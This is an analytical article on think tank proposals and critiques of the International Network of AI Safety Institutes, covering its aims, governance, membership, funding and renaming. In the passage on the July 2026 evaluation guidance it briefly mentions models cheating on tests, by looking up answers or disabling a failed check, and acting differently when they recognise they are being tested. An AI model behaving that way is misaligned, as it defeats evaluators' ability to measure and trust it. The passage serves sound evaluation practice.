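# Think tank proposals and critiques of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

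## What the Network was when the analysts wrote about it

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their testing methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments announced the plan at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. Since December 2025 they have used the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The founding documents left open what the Network should work on, who should run it, who could join and what information members should share. Researchers at several think tanks and universities proposed answers, most of them in the second half of 2024.

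### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and does or funds safety research, usually without regulatory power. An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do or how it behaves, especially where harm could result. For example, a tester might check how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

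*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes what the three earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, had in common. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced models. They had no general responsibility for AI policy and no power to regulate. They did research, wrote guidelines meant to change what companies do, and acted as go-betweens for governments, industry and the public.

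The national AI safety institutes followed a British model. The UK government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Other governments adapted existing organizations. Singapore, for instance, gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a university research body.

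The EU AI Office fits the definition worst. This European Commission body represents the EU in the Network, but it also enforces the EU AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, stated flatly in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that the office is not an AISI. CFG pointed to the office's powers and its slow start, since its AI safety unit still had no head more than a hundred days after the office launched.

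In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compared AISIs to the US highway safety agency. That agency crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, which manufacturers use in their advertising. An institute could in time do the same for AI models, so that companies would compete on safety. The comparison leaves out the agency's power to order recalls, and the UK and US institutes had no similar power.

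### Why governments wanted to link them

Before the Network existed, the institutes worked together in pairs. The US and UK signed a memorandum in April 2024, the US opened a technical dialogue with the EU AI Office, and the UK made agreements with Canada and France. CSIS gave three reasons for going beyond these two-party arrangements.

One problem was that governments did not agree on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, or on what steps a proper test involves. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, for example, calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either word technically. Allen and Adamson wanted the institutes to develop common metrics. Each country could still require a different level of robustness, as countries do with cars and aircraft, but all would measure it the same way. Otherwise, a company might have to prove a product safe by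 ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which would act as a barrier to trade.

They also expected economies of scale from dividing up research, since the institutes could avoid duplicating each other's work. The more established institutes had roughly 20 to 30 staff each, and several others were still hiring.

The remaining reason was American leadership, specifically the chance to influence EU rules. Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for developers of the largest models, meaning those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Almost all of those developers were American. If the Network's work was far enough along in time, the Office might borrow from it. Even if it wasn't, the US government would have direct contact with the people writing the codes. This is a good argument for US participation, but it gives countries like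 Kenya or Singapore no reason to take part, so the case for every other member rests on the other two reasons.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was more ambitious. Its *Safer together* (2024) suggested that members could respond jointly to AI incidents and recognise each other's evaluations, so that all of them would accept a test by one institute. It also warned against too much division of labour, because an institute that relies on a partner for critical safety work would lose that work if a diplomatic dispute ended the partnership.

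Analysts already disagreed about how much agreement this requires. CSIS held that countries can share a scale and set their own limits. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) argued that a network would improve safety only if its members agreed on risk thresholds as well as on testing.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is about one page long. The leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US adopted it on 21 May 2024.

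The operative paragraph begins "These steps may include" and goes on to list possible activities:

- using existing initiatives
- strengthening each other's research, testing and guidance
- sharing information about models, "as appropriate"
- monitoring AI harms and safety incidents
- exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, "where appropriate"
- setting up shared technical resources
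- promoting research security

The Network appears only at the end of the text, as a "shared ambition" to develop one "among key partners". The text does not define "key partners", and it includes no specific goals, deadlines, voting rules, budget or secretariat (a standing office to organise meetings and keep records). The UK government used firmer language in a press release the same day, announcing that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" a network.

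The Network's membership changed before its first meeting. In September 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the list of members for that meeting. It included Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, and left out Germany and Italy, which had signed but would now take part only through the EU. No published rule governed either change. Members evidently did not need to have an institute, since CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had yet made clear whether it would set one up.

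The San Francisco meeting took place on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that then housed the US AISI, described the programme in its fact sheet on the launch of the Network (2024). Officials met with AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. They discussed the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text; the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on; and risk assessment. The members also presented a first joint testing exercise and agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They discussed at the meeting how to put these principles into practice.

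The US government also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, none of it the Network's own money. Australia and South Korea contributed from national programmes, and three philanthropic funders gave a total of $4.25 million. The American share of $3.8 million came from the foreign aid agency USAID, for work on safe AI in its partner countries that included research on AI-generated content. The contributions add up to the announced total only if they include just one year of South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years.

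In their mission statement of 21 November, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For research, they planned to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. For testing, they planned to work towards common best practices, perhaps through joint exercises. For guidance, they planned shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. For inclusion, they planned to give other countries information and tools in an accessible form. The paragraph on each area contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member kept the right to decide what it would share.

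By the end of November 2024, the Network had ten members and four areas of work, with the US AISI as chair. According to the NIST fact sheet, the members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. Neither founding text sets rules for admitting new members or settling disagreements, or requires anyone to share test results.

Just before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". This was still accurate after the mission statement, which created no staff or common fund. They saw some advantage in this loose arrangement, because members could still choose almost any structure. But they thought a more formal one would make members feel more responsible for the result.

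### The analysts and their evidence

Three of the analyses draw on direct contact with people in the field. The earliest, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), is a July 2024 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. It summarises a small expert workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an idea came from an academic or an official who would have to carry it out.

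Alex Petropoulos's CFG brief, published in September 2024, draws on desk research and semi-structured interviews with institute staff and outside researchers, and compares six institutions in detail. Allen and Adamson of CSIS wrote their paper in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. They reviewed public statements by the institutes and the officials responsible for them, and also talked privately with government officials. Their paper is therefore a good source on what the institutes intended to do, though most had not yet done much that anyone could examine.

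Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that relies largely on analogies with older international bodies, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates action against money laundering. The Future Society reviewed governments' commitments and the institutes' existing partnerships for its report *Weaving a Safety Net*, which it summarized in *Safer together*.

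In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London sorted types of information by the benefits of sharing them and the damage a leak could do. The paper came out in March 2025, after the Network's first meeting, but Thurnherr did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in the summer of 2024.

Some of the funders had a stake in the subject. Microsoft, which paid for the CSIS paper, had signed an October 2024 letter in which AI companies asked Congress to establish the US AISI in law. Allen and Adamson mention that letter when they describe industry's support for such institutes. Their case for common definitions does not depend on the letter, but their account of how willingly companies cooperate deserves some caution. Brookings disclosed that it receives unrestricted donations from Meta and stated that the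 money did not influence its findings.

The analysts also borrowed from one another. Adan and colleagues adapted their list of shareable information from Thurnherr's paper, then unpublished, and Thurnherr thanked Araujo, Guest and three contributors to the Oxford memo. Araujo and colleagues took most of the data in their overview of the institutes from the CFG brief, whose classification of the institutes' roles came from a forthcoming IAPS publication. Agreement between two of these works is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both may be repeating one judgement.

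The Network had hardly any record for the analysts to assess, so their work is best read as proposals and forecasts. CFG acknowledged that it was too early to judge outcomes and, like Brookings, warned that the US election of November 2024 could change American policy on AI. Thurnherr wrote that the proposed framework would become outdated if, for example, a member withdrew or the Network's structure changed.

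### Timeline

- **November 2023:** The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes.
- **21 May 2024:** Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Statement.
- **September 2024:** The US government announced the ten initial members.
- **20–21 November 2024:** The members met in San Francisco and issued their mission statement.
- **February 2025:** The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.
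- **June 2025:** The US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **December 2025:** CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, as NIST later reported. The new name and the UK's role as Network Coordinator became public on 9 December, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).
- **February 2026:** UK AISI published a post on the San Diego discussions and the questions they had left open.
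- **July 2026:** The members met in Seoul and completed their first best practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
- **9 November 2026:** Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety that mentions a role for the Network in making evaluations more comparable. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists four Network members among the signatories: Canada, France, Japan and the UK.

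## What work the Network should do, and the charge that its aims are vague

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS objected that the Seoul Statement set out no specific goals or means of reaching them. Allen and Adamson argued that cooperation takes staff time and sometimes money, so small institutes needed to know which kinds would be worth the effort.

CSIS advised the members to start with a few projects they could finish soon, in areas where their functions and skills already overlapped. It found nine functions in the institutes' public statements, and most members planned to perform the same seven, including research, testing and writing guidelines. CSIS said the members should first agree on a research agenda. It also wanted a detailed statement of the Network's goals, scope and working methods, perhaps with a full list of the risks that members would test for. It proposed two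 deadlines, the San Francisco meeting and the Paris summit of February 2025.

At a minimum, the institutes should agree on what terms like "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) mean. A common approach to testing could come later.

### Three tests for choosing work

Adan and colleagues at IAPS offered more explicit criteria. The work should be urgent and important for safety. It should also suit the institutes, which are unusually technical for government bodies, and be work on which they can achieve more together than alone. Adan and colleagues thought standards, information sharing and evaluations best met these criteria.

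Adan and colleagues' main example of a standard was the safety framework, a company's published account of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. The work was urgent because a group of companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. As far as they knew, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done so, and there was little agreement on what a framework had to contain. The work also suited the institutes, which could measure how far a safeguard reduces a particular risk and work out how to check that a company keeps its promises. Collaborating on a shared view of what makes a good framework would help keep national rules from diverging if governments later relied on the frameworks.

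Adan and colleagues left the question of how much risk is acceptable out of the Network's scope. They considered it more a question of values than of evidence. For example, a test might find that a safeguard blocks 95 of 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, but a government would still have to decide whether five successful attempts are tolerable.

This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A safety framework must set the level of capability at which a company has to act, and any choice of level implies a view about how much risk is tolerable. Adan and colleagues themselves hoped that joint work on evaluations would lead to shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief that Guest mentored, goes further and gives safety thresholds for frontier models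 as an example of a standard that a small group of like-minded governments could set.

### Wider ambitions

The Future Society wanted the Network to run services as well as agree on methods. In *Safer together*, it proposed that members set up protocols for sharing data, running joint evaluations and contacting each other in an emergency, so that they could respond quickly to an AI failure or security breach. Institutes could also specialise, with some working on incident response and others on technical evaluations, which would reduce competition for scarce staff. If members recognised each other's evaluations, developers would not have to repeat the same test in several countries.

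Mutual recognition has to wait for the common testing approach that CSIS put off, because a government has little reason to accept a foreign result if it does not trust the method. Specialisation makes members rely on their partners, a risk that The Future Society itself warned about and that soon proved real. The US took no part in the Network's second and third joint testing exercises, according to Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. Any member that had left a critical kind of testing to the Americans would have had to find another partner.

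Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, asked which AI issues call for international action at all. They assessed nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- **Cross-border externalities:** one country's AI systems can cause harm in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** developers can avoid strict rules by moving to a country with looser ones.
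- **Uneven governance capacity:** some states lack the skills or money to do the work themselves.
- **Interoperability:** different countries' rules and systems need to work together.

The study found strong benefits from international coordination on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, content provenance (showing where an image or text came from) and oversight of computing providers. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of six partners in the study, concluded that governments should handle these areas nationally or with less international coordination. Most institutes have no authority over computing providers, but the other four high-benefit areas are close to their work. The study therefore supports much of what IAPS and The Future Society proposed.

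The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was more concerned with what heads of government were discussing. Safety was the only subject of the Bletchley summit in 2023, but it shared the agenda with innovation and inclusivity in Seoul and was expected to be one of five topics in Paris. The group's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) urged the institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus" by pressing their own leaders. It argued that work and culture could be left to national governments, but that without global agreement on safety, every country would be exposed to the risks allowed by the least careful one.

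LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advised nearly the opposite, a narrow technical mandate that kept the Network out of contentious policy debates. CSIS saw the same change in the summits and thought it might help, because "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation" was easier to promote than "doom and gloom". The Center for AI Policy was asking a lot of the institutes, which are government bodies and would have had to lobby the politicians who fund them. But under LaRivee's approach, the Network would be badly placed to defend its purpose when policy changes, because it would have stayed out of policy debates.

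### Relations with other international bodies

In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, placed the emerging Network in a "hodgepodge" of bodies working on AI that also included the OECD. The UN was preparing its own scientific report at the time. The analysts broadly agreed that the Network should supply technical expertise and leave political agreements to others.

CSIS used the G7's loosely worded code of conduct as its example. The G7 had asked the OECD to help fill in the details, and Allen and Adamson thought the Network could contribute testing tools. They noted that the diplomats who staff many such initiatives lack the institutes' technical depth.

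Adan and colleagues thought the Network could bring speed and expertise to the UN's planned scientific panel and gain in return some of the legitimacy that a group of ten members lacks. The Future Society was more cautious, recommending that the Network work with the UN selectively to protect its independence and technical focus. It also warned the UN against giving the institutes so much weight that countries without one were pushed aside. It proposed more work with the OECD, including jointly monitoring AI incidents, tracking compliance with the G7 code and writing annual risk assessments.

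The standards bodies posed a different problem because they are slow. The main forum, a joint committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, had 39 participating members and 31 published AI standards in August 2024. It typically revises a standard only every five years. LaRivee wanted the Network to advise such bodies, and IAPS thought that agreement among the institutes could feed into the bodies' formal processes.

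*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three arrangements by speed, legitimacy and expertise:

| Who sets the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
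| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared terminology |

The three could run at the same time, and the institutes could later submit their own standards to the ISO/IEC committee. But most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards.

New America doubted that technical experts were enough. It proposed wider dialogues that would include civil society, universities, policymakers and business. These would be modelled loosely on the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met to discuss how to limit nuclear risks.

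### What the members agreed in 2024

The mission statement met only part of CSIS's request. It named four areas of work but set no targets or deadlines and did not list the risks to be tested. The other documents from San Francisco, which NIST summarised in its fact sheet, were more specific.

| CSIS asked for | Result by the end of November 2024 |
|---|---|
| A few attainable projects | A pilot joint test and a statement on risk assessment |
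| A research agenda | An agenda on AI-generated content only |
| A detailed statement of goals | Four broad areas of work |
| Dates | A plan to discuss a roadmap to the Paris summit and beyond |
| A common testing method (later) | An intention to work towards best practices |

The research agenda covered how robust existing methods of marking or tracing AI-generated content are, what new methods might work, and how to stop models from producing harmful material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The subject is urgent, and Dennis and colleagues' finding on content provenance supports international work on it. It is less clear that institutes set up to test the most advanced models should do this work.

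The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) welcomed the research funding and the joint test. On this record, critics were right to call the mission statement vague, but the charge was too harsh on the meeting as a whole.

### The new name

The UK government said in its press release of 9 December 2025 that the new name reflected "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement and evaluation keep pace with AI. It also linked public trust in AI to adoption, jobs and business growth, much as CSIS had suggested a year earlier. The word "safety" appears in the release only in the old name, and the government did not explain why the members had dropped it.

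Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, had reported the name change a day earlier for the news service MLex, citing a draft document that described a "re-focus". The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. Three weeks before the announcement, Rachovitsa wrote that a UK and US proposal to rename the Network had been rejected. The press release does not mention this earlier proposal or explain what changed.

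### The consensus of February 2026

The first product under the new name was a short list of principles, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The members agreed on eight points, most of them ordinary good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, check for errors, report uncertainty, and publish their methods so others can repeat the work. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

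The five open questions are more revealing:

- Should evaluations use risk models?
- What should evaluators with limited resources prioritise?
- What information should they share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

A risk model is a theory of how something an evaluation measures could lead to real-world harm. For example, it might connect a high score on a biology test to the chance that someone could make a weapon. Supporters of risk models want evaluations to address concrete dangers like this. Some participants replied that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. The Network's members had therefore not agreed on whether their tests should begin from a risk model.

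The US described its aims differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI took part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This is close to CSIS's 2024 argument for American leadership, though CSIS wanted the US to lead on safety.

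### The best practice guidance of July 2026

*Best Practice*, a 20-page document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and it assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. The members chose this subject because new evaluators will probably start with such tests.

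Evaluators should first define the ability they want to measure and check that the chosen test measures it. A test is of little use for comparing top models if they all score about equally well. Scores can also mislead if the questions were in a model's training data.

The most detailed advice concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Without it, an evaluator may underestimate the model. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score rises may end up with settings that work only for those particular questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

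1. Use a handful, perhaps two to five, for initial experiments.
2. Use about 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings.
3. Keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result, and do not look at them during tuning.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test would need a smaller share for tuning. Evaluators should also record the model version and settings, keep full logs and compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

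The guidance then describes ways a test result can be misleading. A model may cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or disabling a check it has failed. It may behave differently when it recognises it is being tested, and evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions it. A company that hosts the model may also be running a degraded version.

The list of omissions is long. The guidance does not explain how to build new evaluations or interpret results. It also leaves out:

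- red teaming
- tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks on their own
- assessments that require expert judgement
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something, compared with an internet search, for example
- open-world evaluations, which the guidance calls an emerging field

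Two of these gaps matter for the charge of vagueness. CSIS gave red teaming as an example of a term that the institutes needed to define together, and the members cited interpreting test results as an example when they promised shared guidance in 2024. The guidance is still the most concrete answer to CSIS so far, because an evaluator can follow it step by step.

It does less well on the IAPS criteria. The work clearly suits the institutes, but automated question-and-answer tests are not the most urgent problem in AI safety. The gain from collaboration is also modest, because the text mostly combines what three members had already written. It relies heavily on a draft guide from NIST and adds material from the British and Singaporean institutes.

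Individual institutes took up some of the open questions. UK AISI reported that Singapore had published a paper on testing whole systems, Canada had published one on sharing information, and France had published one on priorities. It listed none on risk models. The French institute advised evaluators to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The members plan to give particular attention next to AI agents, which they had already explored in a joint exercise, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported.

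### Two readings of the narrower remit

The favourable reading of the change is that the Network, whose aims had been vague, found a task it could do. The UK government and its institute present the change this way, and the new focus fits the technical mandate that LaRivee recommended before the first meeting. It may also have helped keep the US involved. After staying out of two joint tests, the US hosted the December 2025 meeting and supplied much of the basis for the guidance. The timing does not prove that the new focus brought the US back, but the Network would have been much weaker without the country where most leading developers are based.

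Critics argue that the Network gave up its founding purpose. Rachovitsa made the main argument shortly before the new name was announced. She defines AI security as protecting systems from outside threats and malicious actors, while AI safety also covers unintended harm to individuals and society. She argued that if institutes stop studying those harms, the risks will remain speculative and governments will have no evidence to act on. She quoted the director of South Korea's institute: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

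The US made a similar change at home in 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations it works with. The National (2026) reported that the new goals included AI innovation and adoption, and FedScoop described a continuing "trend away from safety". But this is evidence only about American policy, which the Network's other members did not necessarily share.

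The July guidance gives the critics some support because it omits red teaming, propensity evaluations and uplift studies, which all help to connect a model's score with possible harm. But the members did not exclude safety from their work. They name assessing the risk of cyber misuse as a valid reason to run an evaluation, and they say later publications may cover the missing methods.

A 2026 commentary by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, took neither side. Granados Hernández, who held a Google-funded fellowship, described a "cacophony" of efforts by the G7, the EU, the US and the UN, and warned that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. CSIS had hoped the Network would solve this problem, but she mentioned the Network only briefly and by its old name. She recommended that governments turn to the British institute for an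 independent assessment in the next AI crisis.

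## Who should run the Network and who should belong to it

The Network had no office or staff of its own when it first met. According to Adan and colleagues, the British and American institutes arranged its meetings and passed information between members, with help from agencies such as the US State Department. Each government paid for its own part of the work. The Network therefore depended on two governments remaining willing to coordinate it, and The Future Society and IAPS both looked for a more durable arrangement.

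### Where to put a secretariat

The Future Society envisioned a secretariat that would align research agendas, run working groups, handle admissions, draft the Network's terms of reference, raise money and represent the Network abroad. Its paper *Safer together* compared three ways to set one up.

Members could take turns running the Network, as countries do in the G7. This would share out the work and keep any one country from controlling the agenda, and each host could bring its own expertise. But each host could change the priorities, and the Network would lose some institutional knowledge at every handover.

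A permanent office in one country, like the World Bank's in Washington, would avoid those breaks. Its staff could plan years ahead and use the host's existing contacts. But other members might come to see the Network as the host's project, and some regions might stay away.

An organisation such as the UN or the OECD could also host the office. It would bring legitimacy, contacts in countries without an institute, legal immunity for members and a way to charge them in proportion to GDP. But The Future Society expected this arrangement to be slow. AI companies might find it harder to share their models with such a body, and the most advanced systems might get less attention as the host balanced its members' interests.

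Adan and colleagues proposed a secretariat with permanent and rotating posts. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would always have people in it. One to three other members would join them for limited periods. The secretariat would help members cooperate without becoming a power centre of its own. More posts could rotate as other countries built up their institutes.

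### Money and votes

To fund a secretariat, Adan and colleagues suggested voluntary contributions from governments at first, and perhaps a formula based on GDP later. A common fund could also pay for working groups, including the costs of members that could not otherwise afford to take part. Companies and foundations might sponsor particular projects, but only under stronger transparency rules.

Allen and Adamson of CSIS focused more on who would make the Network's decisions. In 2024 no member led the others, and members acted by consensus or opted in to the projects they liked. Allen and Adamson thought consensus built goodwill but made it hard to get much done. They also thought a single leader might seem unfair, and a rotating one might be ineffective or favour its own interests.

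One proposal was to give more influence to members that contributed more time, money and expertise, which would also give the others a reason to contribute more. CSIS expected this to put the UK and the US in charge. It wanted the US to lead, but said the US government should earn that position by committing resources.

The budgets of the time are difficult to compare, because CSIS mostly looked for annual figures and CFG often reported totals:

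- **UK:** CSIS's sources put the budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. CFG's summary gives £100 million "secured until 2030", which sounds like far less per year. But its fuller account describes more than £100 million as the initial investment, with a further promise to keep yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030.
- **US:** CFG gave $10 million for 2024/25. CSIS noted a request for another $47.7 million in fiscal year 2025, which also covered wider work on AI research, standards and testing.
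- **Canada:** Both reported C$50 million. CSIS did not know over what period, while CFG found it in a five-year budget, which makes it about C$10 million a year.
- **EU:** CFG reported €46.5 million to set up the whole AI Office, taken from existing budgets. CSIS expected the Office's safety unit, which does most of the work of an AISI, to have about 50 staff.

On these figures, the UK was spending more than six times as much as the US, and the increase requested from Congress would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Read strictly, the CSIS rule would therefore have made the UK the leader. Basing contributions on GDP would have favored the US, which has by far the largest economy in the group. CSIS offered no formula for weighing money against expertise or staff time, so its rule could justify either country's claim to lead.

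### The end of American leadership

The US was the Network's "inaugural chair", according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* of November 2024. President Trump took office two months later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he rescinded the previous administration's main executive order on AI within hours, and that the founding director of the US institute resigned soon afterwards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute but kept many of its core functions.

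Singer and colleagues also warned of a shortfall in the Network's research funding, because the administration had largely dismantled USAID, the source of the American share. They attributed the full $11 million announced in San Francisco to the US, but only about a third of it was American, and the cuts did not affect the other pledges.

A permanent secretariat in Washington would have been in serious trouble at this point. The IAPS hybrid would have fared better, because the British staff could have kept working. An office at the OECD or UN would also have survived, but it would still have needed the institutes' technical staff to do the work.

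In December 2025 the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government described the job only as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI around the world. It announced no budget, staff, length of term or powers over other members, and did not explain how the members had chosen the UK or what had happened to the US role as chair. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute referred to the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean a one-year term. It also promised to lead work on more detailed best practice documents.

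The first of those documents was ready by July. The members also met roughly every six months, as CSIS had recommended. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, and planned a meeting in between at the AI summit in India.

CFG predicted in 2024 that the UK would probably remain the leading member, citing its early start and generous funding. By mid-2025, Singer and colleagues reported, UK AISI had more than 100 full-time staff. The UK's appointment fits the idea that members who contribute more have more influence, though no government has given that as the reason. The US kept considerable influence even after it no longer held the chair, since the July guidance relied heavily on a NIST draft.

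### Tiers of membership

The US government called the ten members "initial" when it announced them in September 2024, which suggested that others might follow. Adan and colleagues saw good reasons to expand. Dangerous AI systems can affect any country, and some countries with advanced AI industries, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, were outside the group. New members might also bring money, staff and facilities. But new members might have less expertise and weaker cybersecurity, and existing members would not want to work closely with rivals.

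Their solution was to offer different levels of membership:

| Tier | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an AISI or equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network, for instance by hosting meetings |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources and follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
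| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use some resources | Give expert advice and support public engagement |

Core members would need strong cybersecurity because they could see everything. Associate membership could also suit a country that had a serious safety programme but that core members did not fully trust. Single-project working groups with a fixed end date would let the Network try out a new participant without a permanent commitment.

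CSIS preferred to admit only applicants that showed a minimum level of expertise and capacity, though it did not specify the minimum. The Network would reach other countries through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20. Allen and Adamson denied that they wanted an elite club. They thought developing countries might notice risks that current members had missed, but that members unable to contribute would make cooperation harder for everyone else.

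### Kenya and the EU AI Office

Either scheme would be hard to apply to existing members such as Kenya. Kenya had no institute in 2024, so the IAPS scheme would have made it an associate, without a vote in a network it had helped to found. It might well have failed the CSIS threshold, although that was for prospective members. Allen and Adamson suggested that Kenya and Australia could contribute in specialised ways while the US, the UK and Singapore took on more of the work.

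The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes avoided the problem by defining themselves loosely in their mission statement, as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and listing all ten without ranking them. One argument for equal status is that demoting Kenya, the only African member, would have undercut the promise in the same document to include countries at every level of development. But equal status does not pay for staff or computing, and a common fund would have helped with those costs.

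The EU AI Office has plenty of authority but is arguably the wrong kind of body. CFG attributed this to the European Commission's decision to give a safety institute's duties to an office it had designed to enforce the AI Act. The think tank suggested leaving regulation to the office and moving the safety research to a new scientific body, perhaps a "CERN for AI".

Araujo and colleagues were less strict about the definition, since in practice the office acts as an AISI abroad. Its capacity also gives it a good claim to core membership, because a safety unit of 50 people would be larger than most institutes were in 2024. Its powers matter more. *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that the EU office has a legal guarantee of access to models, which other institutes lack, and that such differences in mandate can make it harder to share data.

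Voting would be another complication because France and the EU are both members. France would have its own vote and a share in the EU's, while Germany and Italy would have only a share in the EU's.

### China

Adan and colleagues proposed two ways to involve China without making it a core member. The Chinese government could become an associate and join discussions on shared concerns, much as the UK had invited Chinese officials to only some of the Bletchley meetings. Alternatively, the Network could admit individual Chinese scientists or institutions as observers. Their candidates included a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry that evaluates AI models.

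At that time China had no official national institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to the AISIs. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. They found that it was a coalition whose main job was to represent China abroad. It had no apparent staff or budget of its own and did not test models, although some of its member organisations did. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

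CnAISDA gives the Network a Chinese organization to invite, but it does not fit any of the membership tiers well. Associate membership seems the best fit, because CnAISDA is too close to the government to be an ordinary observer and lacks the capacity expected of a core member. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT both belong to CnAISDA, so inviting them separately would no longer keep the Chinese state at a distance, and may never have done so.

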